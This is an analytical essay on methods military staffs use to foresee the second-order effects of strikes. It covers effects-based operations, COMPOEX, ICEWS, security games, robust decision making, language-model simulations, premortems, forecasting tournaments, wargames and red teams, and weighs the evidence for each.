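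A low confidence score for an unusual scenario may be correct, because most unusual scenarios don't happen. The problem is ranking scenarios by probability alone, as some software does. Suppose an opponent has a 60% chance of responding to an attack with a limited strike that would do 10 units of damage, and a 2% chance of closing a vital strait, which would do 500. The expected damage is 6 units from the strike and 10 from the closure, so the less likely response deserves more attention. If the chance of closure is only 1%, its expected damage falls to 5 and the order reverses. The break-even point is 1.2%, so ranking the two correctly requires estimating the chance of closure to within a percentage point, even though such a closure may never have happened before.

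## Can second-order effects be calculated in advance?

The largest attempt to calculate such reactions was effects-based operations, which American air planners developed in the 1990s. Planners began with the result they wanted, such as an enemy that does not attack shipping, and worked back to the actions that might produce it. In the early 2000s US Joint Forces Command, which then developed new methods for all the services, turned the approach into a computer-assisted procedure. The reasoning, according to the briefing slide *Effects Based Operations and Operational Net Assessment* (2002), was that the more a staff knows about the enemy, the surroundings and its own side, the lower the risk of unintended consequences.

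In 1999, NATO bombed bridges over the Danube in Serbia to cut supplies to Serbian troops in Kosovo. The bridges fell, but the bombing also had the kind of side effect planners hoped to avoid, because Hungary and Bulgaria, which had both supported NATO, lost trade.

### The opponent as a system of systems

The procedure for collecting this knowledge was called Operational Net Assessment. US Joint Forces Command's *Doctrinal Implications of Operational Net Assessment (ONA)* (2004) describes how analysts divided an opponent into six linked systems: political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information. In each system they looked for nodes, which are people, places or things the system depends on. They built a database in which every entry connected a desired effect to a node, an action against that node and the resources the action would need. Each entry was also supposed to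 list secondary and unintended effects.

The pamphlet's example is an imaginary Strait of Hondo, which a country called Red might close. The desired effect is that Red does not mine the strait. Red could lay mines from ships or aircraft, so its ports and airfields are nodes, and military action against them is one option. But mines would also hurt trade for Red and neutral countries, so their leaders are nodes too, and diplomatic or economic pressure might work. In a crisis, planners would take courses of action from the finished database instead of starting from nothing.

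The database was broader than a list of targets ranked by military importance, and a staff could have recorded the Danube trade in it. But it stored analysts' beliefs about reactions and could not test them itself. If an analyst wrote that economic pressure would persuade Red's leader, every plan built on that entry relied on that guess.

The number of possible links grows very quickly as a model adds nodes. A modest model with 100 nodes has 9,900 possible one-way links and 970,200 possible chains of three nodes. Most don't matter, but somebody has to decide which do. Longer chains are also less likely to happen as planned. If a plan depends on five reactions in a row and each is 90% likely, there is only a 59% chance that all five will happen.

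US Joint Forces Command estimated that one database could take up to a year to build, and conceded that civilian agencies were unlikely to provide much of the necessary cooperation soon. It still reported that the method had contributed to the American side's success in Millennium Challenge 2002, a large military exercise. That success is poor evidence for the method. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general commanding the opposing side, sank much of the simulated American fleet early on, and the organisers then refloated it and restricted what he could do.

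### Why Mattis ended it

In August 2008 General James Mattis, the head of US Joint Forces Command, announced that the command would no longer "use, sponsor, or export" effects-based operations or the analysis methods attached to them. In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, he argued that the approach required more knowledge of the enemy than anyone could obtain and promised more predictability than war allows. The approach also led headquarters to demand large amounts of information, which slowed decisions and moved them away from commanders in the field.

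Mattis's main example was Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah in Lebanon. According to a US Army study he cites, some Israeli officers had come to believe that precise air attacks on critical systems could paralyse an enemy, with little need for ground forces. One postwar analysis found the doctrine's terminology so complicated that the thousands of officers who had to apply it could not understand it. Mattis accepts that Israel performed poorly for several reasons, so the war can't show how much damage the doctrine did by itself.

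He still kept the analysis of nodes for what he called closed systems, such as power grids, road networks and railways, because staff can measure effects there. Engineers can calculate which lines will overload if a substation fails, since electricity follows physical laws. But even a grid stops being a closed system once the people who run it decide to reroute power.

Mattis's statement that it is "not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome of an action" is too broad if taken literally, because even an order to take a bridge rests on a prediction that holding it will help. His alternative was to state the commander's purpose clearly, let subordinates decide how to achieve it, and correct course through constant feedback. This works well when results appear quickly, but less well when they take months, as in the earlier example of strikes A and B, where recruits join an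 insurgency over seven months.

### What the defenders answered

Supporters replied that Mattis had attacked a distorted version. *The Assault on EBO* (2013) puts their case in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is not neutral because its publisher is an association that promotes the Air Force. It reports that Joint Forces Command had added the net assessment and its software over the Air Force's objections. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, had meant something simpler, that planners should decide what result an attack should have and destroy no more than that result requires. For example, Iraqis shut down power plants to keep them from being bombed, which achieved the purpose without destroying the plants.

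Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) likewise argued that the original principles never required perfect intelligence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It* reported other airmen's argument that the approach could have helped avoid the disaster in Iraq after 2003, because planners would have had to say what they wanted after the main fighting and what it would take.

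Mattis counted the air campaigns of 1991 and 1999 as evidence that precision strikes alone had been ineffective, while two Air Force colonels, Carpenter and Andrews, called both campaigns proof of success. Their reply is excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *And the EBO beat (debate) goes on* (2008). A commenter below that article relayed the complaint that people credited every success to effects-based operations in hindsight and blamed every failure on doing them badly. Neither side produced a list of predictions made before each campaign with a count of how many came true, which would have answered the complaint.

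Defenders and critics of the effects-based approach agreed more about the software than their dispute suggests. Carpenter and Andrews wrote that Joint Forces Command had ruined a useful idea by tying it to deterministic computer models. Van Riper, one of the fiercest critics, granted that Deptula had been right to make targeting officers think about systems and not just individual targets. Air Force doctrine later kept the effects-based approach as "a way of thinking", without the software. By then, almost nobody in the debate defended the claim that a computer could predict an enemy society's reactions.

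### COMPOEX

A database of links is static, but a simulation can calculate how one change leads to another over time. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built one with Joint Forces Command called COMPOEX (Conflict Modeling, Planning, and Outcomes Experimentation Program). It joined models of a country's politics, economy, security forces, society, infrastructure and information, some more detailed than others.

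Planners first ran the models without intervention to get a baseline. They then placed diplomatic, informational, military and economic actions on a timeline, ran the simulation again and compared the results. The display showed which variables had changed, which others had influenced them, and which events had crossed a preset threshold. A planner could see, for instance, that in the model a security operation had harmed the economy several months later.

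*A Human-Centered C2 Assessment of Model and Simulation Enhanced Planning Tools* (Hansberger, Spain and Schreiber, 2014) evaluated a two-week trial in which 25 people planned for Afghanistan. During the second week they tried 592 different actions, far more than they could have worked through on paper. Building the models had taken about 745 hours, including a workshop with Afghanistan experts. A separate planning cell had spent about 8,000 hours on a network of nodes and its database.

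Some of these comparisons make COMPOEX look better than it was. The evaluation's figure of 62.5 hours of work for each intended effect includes six effects that the teams had only begun. Dividing the week's 1,000 hours by the ten effects in the finished plan gives 100 hours for each. The participants had a combined 31.5 years of experience of Afghanistan, so few of them were well placed to notice an implausible result.

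Hansberger and colleagues also compared the participants' ideas of how Afghan affairs fitted together with those of experts, and found that the participants' ideas moved closer to the experts' during the trial. That is a benefit if the experts were right, although two weeks of reading and discussion might have had a similar effect. The evaluation measured predictive value through the participants' own ratings. It did not check the plan's forecasts against later events in Afghanistan, which a commander would need before relying on them.

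COMPOEX did not become a standard tool. According to an email exchange collected in *COMPOEX* (Hansberger, 2009), Pacific Command had stopped using it and Joint Forces Command had shelved it. Analysts for the Office of the Secretary of Defense were still using it, with contractors operating it, to plan for an African country whose name was secret. Alexander Kott, who took part in that exchange, co-wrote a paper on such models. *The Role of PMESII Modeling in a Continuous Cycle of Anticipation* (Kott and Morse, 2016) warns that any collection of them is incomplete, that how to combine different kinds is poorly understood, and that they are difficult to validate. It recommends using them only as aids to human analysis.

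### Forecasting crises with ICEWS

The claims made for another DARPA programme, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), were easier to check. According to NSI, a contractor on the government's team, ICEWS was meant to forecast national and international crises so that commands could direct resources to the right places. Its models used data on past events, largely from news reports, to estimate the chance of a rebellion, an insurgency, ethnic or religious violence, a domestic political crisis or an international crisis. Sean O'Brien, who managed the programme, reported in 2010 that the best combination of models had exceeded 80% accuracy for countries in Asia and the Pacific.

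Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that turn out right, is a weak test for rare events. Suppose crises occur in 50 of 1,000 country-months. A model that always forecasts calm is right 950 times, so it is 95% accurate but never warns of a crisis. Another model that correctly forecasts 40 of the 50 crises and raises 40 false alarms also makes 50 errors, so its accuracy is the same.

ICEWS therefore also used recall, the share of actual crises that a model forecasts, and precision, the share of its warnings that come true. In the example, the model that never warns has a recall of 0%. The useful model has a recall of 80% and a precision of 50%, so half of its warnings are false. Whether that is good enough depends on the response to a warning. Sending an extra diplomat on a false alarm does little harm, but sending troops could start the crisis that the model forecast.

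High recall and precision may come mostly from easy cases. A country with an insurgency this month will probably have one next month, so a forecast of no change is often right. Planners care more about when an insurgency will begin or end, which is much harder to forecast.

Another limitation of ICEWS was that it estimated how likely a crisis was, given everything governments were doing. A commander considering a strike needs to know how much that strike would change the likelihood. As with strikes on leaders, records of past events alone rarely show this.

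### Patrols that an attacker can watch

Security games are a narrower method with a better record. They are a branch of game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A defender with too few guards to cover every site chooses how often to protect each one, assuming that an attacker will watch the patrols for weeks before choosing where to strike. The calculation therefore includes the attacker's reaction. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it and responds.

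Suppose a defender has one patrol and two sites. A successful attack would do 10 units of damage at the first site and 4 at the second, and an attack on a guarded site fails. If the patrol always guards the first site, the attacker goes to the second and does 4 units of damage. Choosing which site to guard by a daily coin toss is worse, because the attacker then goes to the first site and succeeds half the time, doing 5 units of damage on average.

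| Chance that the patrol is at the first site | Average loss if the attacker chooses the first site | Average loss if the attacker chooses the second site | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 5/7 (about 71%) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The best schedule makes the average loss the same at both sites. If p is the chance that the patrol is at the first site, the average loss is 10(1 − p) there and 4p at the second. Setting these equal gives p = 5/7 and an average loss of 20/7, or about 2.9.

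In this small game, the defender doesn't have to know what the attacker wants. The schedule keeps the average loss at 2.9 at either site, so even an attacker with quite different priorities can't push it higher. Effects-based planning had no such guarantee because it depended on a correct forecast.

A defender who knows the attacker's aims can do better, but only by taking a risk. If the attacker values the two sites equally, he will attack the site that the patrol guards less often. Guarding the first site slightly more than half the time would send him to the second and cut the loss to about 2. But if the defender is mistaken and the attacker values the first site more, as the defender does, he will attack it, and the loss will be almost 5.

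The guarantee also requires that the list of sites is complete and that each day's draw stays secret, though the attacker may know the odds. If he learns each morning where the patrol is, he always attacks the other site, and the average loss under the 5/7 schedule rises to about 5.7. If the defender has forgotten a third site worth 6, the attacker can attack it and cause a loss of 6. Including that site in the calculation would reduce the worst case to about 3.9 with the same single patrol.

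Los Angeles International Airport began using a program of this kind, called ARMOR, in 2007. Researchers at the University of Southern California built it to schedule vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in the terminals. The US Coast Guard started using a related program, PROTECT, in the port of Boston in 2011. PROTECT's model allowed for attackers who make mistakes by setting the chance of choosing a target proportional to e^(λu), where u is how attractive the target is and λ is how consistently the attacker picks the better option. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and at very high values he almost always picks the best target.

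Evidence that these programs prevent attacks is necessarily indirect. If an airport faced a 2% chance of an attack each year, it would have an 82% chance of going ten years without one even if the new schedule did nothing. The Coast Guard therefore compared its patrols before and after the change. The old patrols had followed weekly patterns that an observer could exploit, and the new ones were harder to predict. A team playing the attacker also judged the new patrols a better deterrent. These findings are good evidence that the patrols became less predictable, but weaker evidence that they reduced the number of attacks.

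Scheduling patrols is also an easier problem than planning a bombing campaign. The sites don't move, the defender knows roughly what each is worth, and the attacker chooses which one to attack. The model doesn't include villagers who may stop giving tips or an ally who may leave the war.

### Plans that work in many futures

Robust decision making extends protection against a bad forecast to problems with less clearly defined rules. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it around 2003. Staff start with several plans, run each through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for the conditions in which each one fails. They then change the plans to remove the worst failures and test them again. In an ordinary analysis, staff estimate the most likely future and look for the best plan for it.

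An invented choice near a border shows how it works. The figures are net gains in whatever unit the staff has agreed.

| Plan | Neighbour would tolerate a border strike | Neighbour would intervene after one |
|---|---|---|
| Strike the large depot at the border | +10 | −40 |
| Strike a smaller depot inland | +6 | +4 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

Planners can compare the plans by regret, the amount by which each falls short of the best plan in the same future. The border strike has a regret of 0 if the neighbour is tolerant and 44 if not. The inland strike's regret is never more than 4, while the regret from waiting can reach 10. A staff that wants to avoid a disastrous mistake would choose the inland strike, although the border strike is better if the neighbour is tolerant.

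The table also shows how precisely the staff needs to estimate the chance of intervention. On average, the border strike is better only if that chance is below about 8.3%. If diplomats disagree over whether it is 20% or 40%, the staff doesn't need to settle the question, because the inland strike is better either way. If they disagree over whether it is 5% or 10%, the choice depends on the answer, and more intelligence could be worth a delay.

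Most applications of the method are civilian, such as planning water supplies for a changing climate, although RAND has also tried it on the mix of munitions the Pentagon should buy. Those decisions allow months of analysis, whereas a targeting staff with an hour could use only something much simpler, such as the table above. The method can also miss the same danger in every future it tests, even if there are thousands. If the underlying model leaves out a neighbouring state, for example, no future will include an intervention by that state, and a plan may look robust because the analysis omitted its main danger.

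### Language models in place of people

Language models seem to save the labour of building such models by hand, since a staff can ask one to play the neighbour's foreign minister and get a fluent reply within seconds. Park and colleagues make predicting enemy plans one of the first steps in their proposed system, and warn that a mistake there can spoil everything built on it. They also describe simulations in which Claude, GPT and Gemini produced attacks and responses for a conflict between Iran and Israel. They take the results as a sign of strategic reasoning, though the plausibility of a move is not evidence that Tehran or Jerusalem would have chosen it.

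The strongest tests so far concern ordinary people in calm conditions. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Stanford researchers interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced them two weeks later. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than established psychological models did.

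These impressive results make it less far-fetched to simulate how a crowd might respond to a leaflet. But survey respondents risk nothing by giving an opinion, while a villager deciding whether to report a bomb to foreign soldiers may be risking his life. A foreign minister also has advisers, rivals and secrets that no interview transcript captures. A 2025 review by Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg found that many social simulations with language models were judged on whether the behaviour looked believable, and that even the more rigorous checks did not establish that the simulations were reliable for their purpose.

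Military tests have mostly used games. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts courses of action. Its developers at the US Army Research Laboratory tested it in an adapted version of StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game. Such a game gives thousands of quick, clear results, which are useful for comparing planning programs, but it doesn't model defection, grief or voting. In Payne's nuclear games, models often escalated. Those games compared a model's forecasts with the moves of other models, so they can't show how well it would forecast a human leader's moves.

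Gallitelli also cites Ukraine's fierce resistance in February 2022 as a reaction that past behaviour did not reveal. Human forecasters failed to predict it too, and a simulation might help them if it led them to consider a response they had ruled out. For that purpose, its outputs need to be varied and coherent, which is much easier to achieve than accuracy.

To test prediction properly, researchers would ask a model how likely a named government or armed group is to respond to an event in a particular way, record the probability, and later compare it with what happened. Testing on past wars is quicker, but the model's training data may include how they ended. Researchers would also have to include cases without retaliation, or a model that always predicts retaliation would look better than it is. No published study appears to have tested a language model in this way on reactions to military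 strikes.

### When reactions can be calculated

Physical consequences are the easiest to calculate. Staff could have worked out in 1999, without any theory of politics, that a fallen bridge would stop barges on the Danube, and a list of who used the river would have shown that this would affect Hungary and Bulgaria. It would have been harder to predict how angry the two governments would become and what they would do about it.

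Researchers can calculate how people react on average when they have many similar cases and chance decides some of them. Condra and Shapiro had about 27,000 district-weeks of data from Iraq, enough for a rough estimate. For conventional combat, Gallitelli cites a database of 752 battles that supports the use of force ratios and similar measures. He also stresses that morale, leadership and cohesion affect the result and are hard to measure.

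Rare political reactions provide too few comparable cases to test forecasts of them. Suppose one model puts the chance that a neighbour intervenes after a strike at 2% and another puts it at 4%. Researchers would need nearly 500 comparable cases to find out reliably which is right, and no border has that many. The difference matters because moving from 2% to 4% doubles the expected harm from intervention.

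A defender can plan for an opponent's deliberate choice without predicting it if the options are few, the list is complete and the defender knows how much harm each outcome would do. Airports meet these conditions, which is why security games suit them. The calculation is also safer if people can see the results soon and change the plan, as the Coast Guard can with its patrols but a military cannot after a strike that brings a neighbouring country into a war.

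Where these conditions fail, staff can still calculate how likely a reaction would have to be to change the decision. In the example of the fuel depot near the border, they can use stocks and consumption to estimate how long the rebels' fuel will last, and drone footage may show how many foreign lorries are usually there. A model cannot reliably predict whether the neighbouring government will send troops. But if retaking the valley is valued at 20 and a war with the neighbour at minus 1,000, the strike is a mistake whenever the chance of intervention exceeds 2%. The commander can ask a diplomat who knows the neighbour whether the risk is really that low.

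## Which planning methods help staffs foresee second-order effects?

To foresee a second-order effect, a staff must first think of it and then judge how likely it is. For example, a commander can ask a diplomat how likely a neighbouring state is to intervene only if someone on the staff has thought of that possibility. Staffs have several methods for these steps. Most are older than decision-support software, but staffs might now use them to check its advice.

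Some tests of these methods count the reasons for failure that people list, others record how confident people say they are in a plan, and a few compare predictions with what happened. Only the last kind measures foresight directly. A longer list may consist of trivial worries, and a staff that loses confidence in a good plan is worse off.

| Method | What the staff do | What tests have found |
|---|---|---|
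| Premortem | Imagine that the plan has failed and explain why | More reasons and lower confidence; in one experiment, better risks |
| Assumption check | List what must be true for the plan to work | Hardly any tests of the method alone |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Score each piece of evidence against every explanation | No gain in accuracy |
| Scored forecasts | Give probabilities and compare them with events | Better accuracy after brief training and in teams |
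| Wargame | Let people play the opponent and third parties | Better predictions from simple role play, in a few past conflicts |
| Red team | Assign people to attack the plan | Mostly individual cases |

### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in 2007. A leader explains the plan and tells the team to assume that it has failed spectacularly. Working alone, each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would usually withhold out of politeness. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete, and the leader looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

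A premortem makes criticism part of the job. McDermott (2023) describes a class in which Klein let participants study the agenda and then asked for comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed that the order of events was odd. In one of Klein's own examples, a premortem on software for planning air campaigns, a previously silent team member pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

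The 30% figure that supporters often cite for the premortem comes from a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, in which people gave about 30% more reasons for an event if they imagined that it had already happened. The researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons, as *The premortem* on the Jason Collins blog points out. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that the premortem makes people 30% better at foreseeing problems, or Klein's later statement that the people in the experiment became better at identifying reasons "correctly".

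In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. After the students had proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Nobody knew whether the plan would have worked, so the loss of confidence may or may not have been justified. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports that the method also lowered 53 students' confidence more than imagining success did. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no clear difference between doing a premortem alone and in a group. If the two work equally well, an officer alone on a night shift could use the method, but a sample that small could easily miss a difference.

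The best evidence that premortems help teams identify risks better comes from Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016). They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams and gave them 45 minutes to identify the risks of adding a new fuse to a torpedo. The case came from a real project, so the researchers knew which serious problems had surprised its managers. Teams using a premortem identified more of these problems than teams that brainstormed, and an expert panel judged more of their risks both creative and plausible. The method also seems to work under time pressure. In an experiment with 52 army cadets, teams committed fewer fouls in timed field exercises after a premortem than after a standard military check of the plan, and took no longer. Neither study tested whether premortems help people foresee how a population or a foreign government would react.

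Teams do not always act on the problems they identify. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023), ten teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons why their video games might fail, and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was among their main worries, yet few teams simplified their designs. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, was more enthusiastic about premortems after reviewing 39 of them at a nuclear site over almost eight years, but its members were assessing their own practice.

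### A premortem on a bridge strike

Suppose software recommends destroying a road bridge because it would delay rebel supplies by ten days. The planner brings together an intelligence analyst, an army engineer, an officer who deals with village councils, a diplomat and an officer from an allied country.

The planner then says: "It is six months from now. The bomb destroyed the bridge and hurt nobody, but the campaign is going worse than if we had left the bridge alone. What happened?" Saying that the strike succeeded makes people think about reactions to it. If the planner said only that the strike had failed, they would probably list bad weather and missed targets, just as the game developers mostly listed problems with their own design and teamwork.

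After five minutes of writing, each person reads out one explanation, and the group agrees on a way to check it or a change to the plan.

| Who | What went wrong | What the staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The rebels took over the ferries and charged every villager who crossed | Count the boats and find out who owns them |
| Engineer | The army needed the bridge for its own advance in spring | Destroy one span and have a replacement ready |
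| Village liaison officer | Farmers could not get their harvest to market and blamed the government | Find out when the harvest ends |
| Diplomat | The bridge carried a power cable to a town across the border | Ask the electricity company |
| Allied officer | The ally's taxpayers had paid for the bridge, and film of its destruction upset them | Call the ally's government before the strike |

None of this contradicts the software's estimate of ten days. The staff might wait two weeks for the harvest, bring down a single span and warn the ally, or they might learn that there is no cable and that the rebels own no boats. They would still miss any secret peace talks that nobody in the room knew about.

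The exercise also favours leaving the bridge alone, because imaginative people can explain the failure of any plan, including a good one. The planner should therefore repeat it, this time assuming that the bridge is still standing six months later and that sparing it was a mistake. The analyst might suggest that the rebels used it to bring up heavy rockets and shell a town. The staff then have stories about how each decision could fail, but the premortem gives no probabilities for choosing between them.

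### Checking assumptions and comparing explanations

In an assumption check, the staff list everything that must be true for the recommendation to be right. For each item they ask why they believe it, what evidence would show that it is false, and whether the plan would still work if it were. The ten-day estimate for the bridge, for example, might depend on rebel lorries having no other route. If the display does not show that assumption, someone who knows the software has to add it to the list.

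Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop colleagues from looking only for evidence that supported their first idea. If a neighbour moves troops to the border, a staff could use it to compare three explanations: an exercise, a bluff or preparation for war. The staff put the explanations in the columns of a table and the evidence in the rows, then rate how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (very badly) to +2 (very well). They delete evidence that fits all the explanations equally well, add up only the negative ratings, and prefer the explanation with the fewest points against it. Finally, they check how far the result depends on doubtful evidence and list future events that would change it.

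Ignoring the positive ratings can produce odd results. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five pieces of evidence. Four fit the first explanation very well and one fits it very badly, so that explanation scores −2. The second explanation has almost no support but only one mild point against it, so it scores −1 and ranks higher. A 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this general kind. A US government handbook calls this technique "highly effective" but, as Mandel and colleagues note, cites no evidence.

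Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts who averaged 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, were trained in the method for half a day and then had to use it. All 50 had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 clues such as his age and language. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%. Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose it, as did 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer, compared with the quarter who would have been right by guessing.

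Only five of the trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the negative evidence. The method also has no step for considering how common each possibility was to begin with, and only three trained analysts used the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the others. The omission was serious in this task because applying Bayes's rule to the clues alone makes the Acanda tribe the most likely of the four, at about 36%, while including the sizes makes it the least likely, at 8%.

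In the experiment, fifteen trained analysts examined whether their conclusion would hold if an assumption changed, but only one untrained analyst did. This is some evidence that the training made people check their assumptions more often, though it did not make their answers noticeably better.

Heuer's method might still help people think of explanations they would otherwise miss, which matters most for second-order effects. This experiment could not show whether it does, because the task listed all four possible tribes. Dhami and colleagues argue that the method is unlikely to do better on real problems, which are much messier than the task in their experiment.

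Simple arithmetic improved accuracy more than the training did. Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities given by the same 50 analysts and found that the untrained group was slightly more accurate than the trained group. Adjusting each person's figures to add up to 100%, and then averaging across people, reduced the average error by 61%.

### Forecasts that somebody scores

A staff can also write down the probability of an effect and later check it against what happened. The forecast question needs a deadline and an outcome that nobody can dispute afterwards, such as "Will rebel supplies return to half their previous level within five days of the strike?" Forecasters give a probability, revise it as news arrives, and receive a Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared error of the probability given to "yes" plus that of the probability given to "no". If a staff says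 20% and supplies recover in time, it scores (0.2 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)², or 1.28. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 2, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

In 2011, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a forecasting tournament between five university teams. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the winning team's experiments over the first two years, which covered 199 questions about world events. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability. The training taught volunteers to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and avoid common errors such as overconfidence.

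These are the average Brier scores in the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Lower is better.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| "Superforecasters" | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

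In the first week, untrained people working alone did little better than someone who always said 50%, although the comparison is rough because some questions had more than two possible answers. Teams improved accuracy more than training did. After the first year, the researchers put the best 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", in teams of 12. They kept their lead in the second year, when lucky guessers would have fallen back, so forecasting takes skill. Ordinary staff officers might not do as well in similar teams.

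In the first year, the researchers also tested scenario training, which taught people to imagine more possible futures. It improved accuracy, but less than probability training did. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the winning team's methods also beat a demanding standard, the simple average of everyone's forecasts.

This is much stronger evidence of foresight than any premortem study offers. But the forecasters received their questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and never had to spot missing ones. A premortem could supply questions for forecasters to answer, but nobody appears to have tested the two methods together on military plans.

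Forecasting the effect of a strike requires estimating the probability of an outcome both with and without the strike, and only one of those estimates can be checked against what happens. The tournament's questions also stayed open for an average of 102 days, while a targeting staff may have an hour. Forecasters could keep an up-to-date estimate of the risk that a neighbouring country intervenes, so that a staff considering a target near the border can start from it.

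### Wargames with human opponents

The organisers of a wargame first decide what they want to learn. They assign teams to play their own side, the opponent and any third states that matter, and give each team its own aims and information. The teams choose their moves without seeing each other's plans. An umpire decides what happens, the teams respond, and after several rounds everyone explains their reasons. In the bridge example, someone playing the neighbouring government could react in a way that no analyst had entered in a database.

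The best evidence that acting out the other side's role improves prediction comes from simple exercises. In studies published in 2002 and 2005, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green gave people disguised descriptions of real conflicts, ranging from a pay dispute to a quarrel between states over water. Groups of students acting out the parties' roles predicted the actual decision about 60% of the time. Experts in game theory and people relying on unaided judgement were right about 30% of the time, close to chance. The studies covered only eight conflicts, and participants chose from a short list of possible decisions. Still, the result suggests that a few junior officers playing the other side for an hour might foresee its reaction better than an expert thinking alone.

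Large military games are harder to test because they usually concern wars that never happen. Their organisers can also undermine them, as in Millennium Challenge 2002. US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on the exercise, which combined live troops with simulation and involved some 13,500 people. Van Riper, leading a fictional state in the Persian Gulf, expected the Americans to attack first. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid interception, then struck with missiles and small boats, sinking 16 American ships in the simulation.

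Van Riper and the organisers disagree about the significance of what happened next. By his account, they refloated the fleet, told him to expose his air defences and barred him from firing at aircraft carrying American troops. When he found that his own staff were receiving different orders, he stopped commanding. He complained that the organisers had scripted the rest of the exercise to confirm the ideas they were supposed to be testing.

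The organisers denied rigging the result. They argued that the exercise was an experiment with many parts, that the live troops were available only for a limited time, and that stopping after the first defeat would have wasted the remaining two weeks. But Joint Forces Command later acknowledged in its own report that the limits on the opposing side had eventually led to a scripted outcome.

Both accounts can be largely true. Refloating the ships was a sensible way to keep testing, provided the organisers recorded the first result as a finding about the plan. But Joint Forces Command credited Operational Net Assessment with a success that came only after the command had restricted the opponent. Organisers can guard against this by writing down before the game which results would count against the plan, and by reporting every restart.

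### Red teams

A red team can challenge a plan without running a full wargame. Its members examine the plan and its evidence for weak assumptions, describe how the opponent could exploit them, and propose at least one alternative. They should work separately from the planners, who may otherwise persuade them too early. The organisation's rules determine whether anyone has to respond to their findings.

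Little controlled evidence exists on whether military red teams improve predictions, and more doubt does not always make a prediction more accurate. Before the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011, a separate group of analysts re-examined the intelligence. Some CIA officers were about 95% sure that he was there, while one member of the group put the probability as low as 40%. He was there, so the Brier scores would be 0.005 for the confident officers and 0.72 for the sceptic. One event can't show who had the better judgement, but an organisation could find out by scoring its red team over many forecasts.

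### Software as the challenger

An army preparing hundreds of strikes a day does not have time to assemble a red team for each. In War on the Rocks, Summers proposes using AI as a "live red team" that continually tests targeting recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. It could also find relevant precedents and warn of allied sensitivities. He presents no trial, and he acknowledges that questioning the software's reasoning could use up the time it saves.

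Two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 show how automated planning support can go wrong. Participants used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game about the Pacific in which a team asked Donovan for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this half an hour into play, and one member said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

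In the other exercise, student strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the software's first recommendation, but they never considered Taiwan, and the software's output also left it out. The human facilitator pointed out the omission.

Wilcox and Metcalf's evidence, which they call anecdotal, is too weak to support their conclusion that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. Taiwan is one of the most discussed subjects in relations between the United States and China, so GPT-4o's training data must have covered it extensively. The more likely problem is that neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and the article doesn't report that anyone asked the software what was missing. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models might do better. The first exercise does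 support their more modest recommendation that staff think about a problem themselves before consulting the software.

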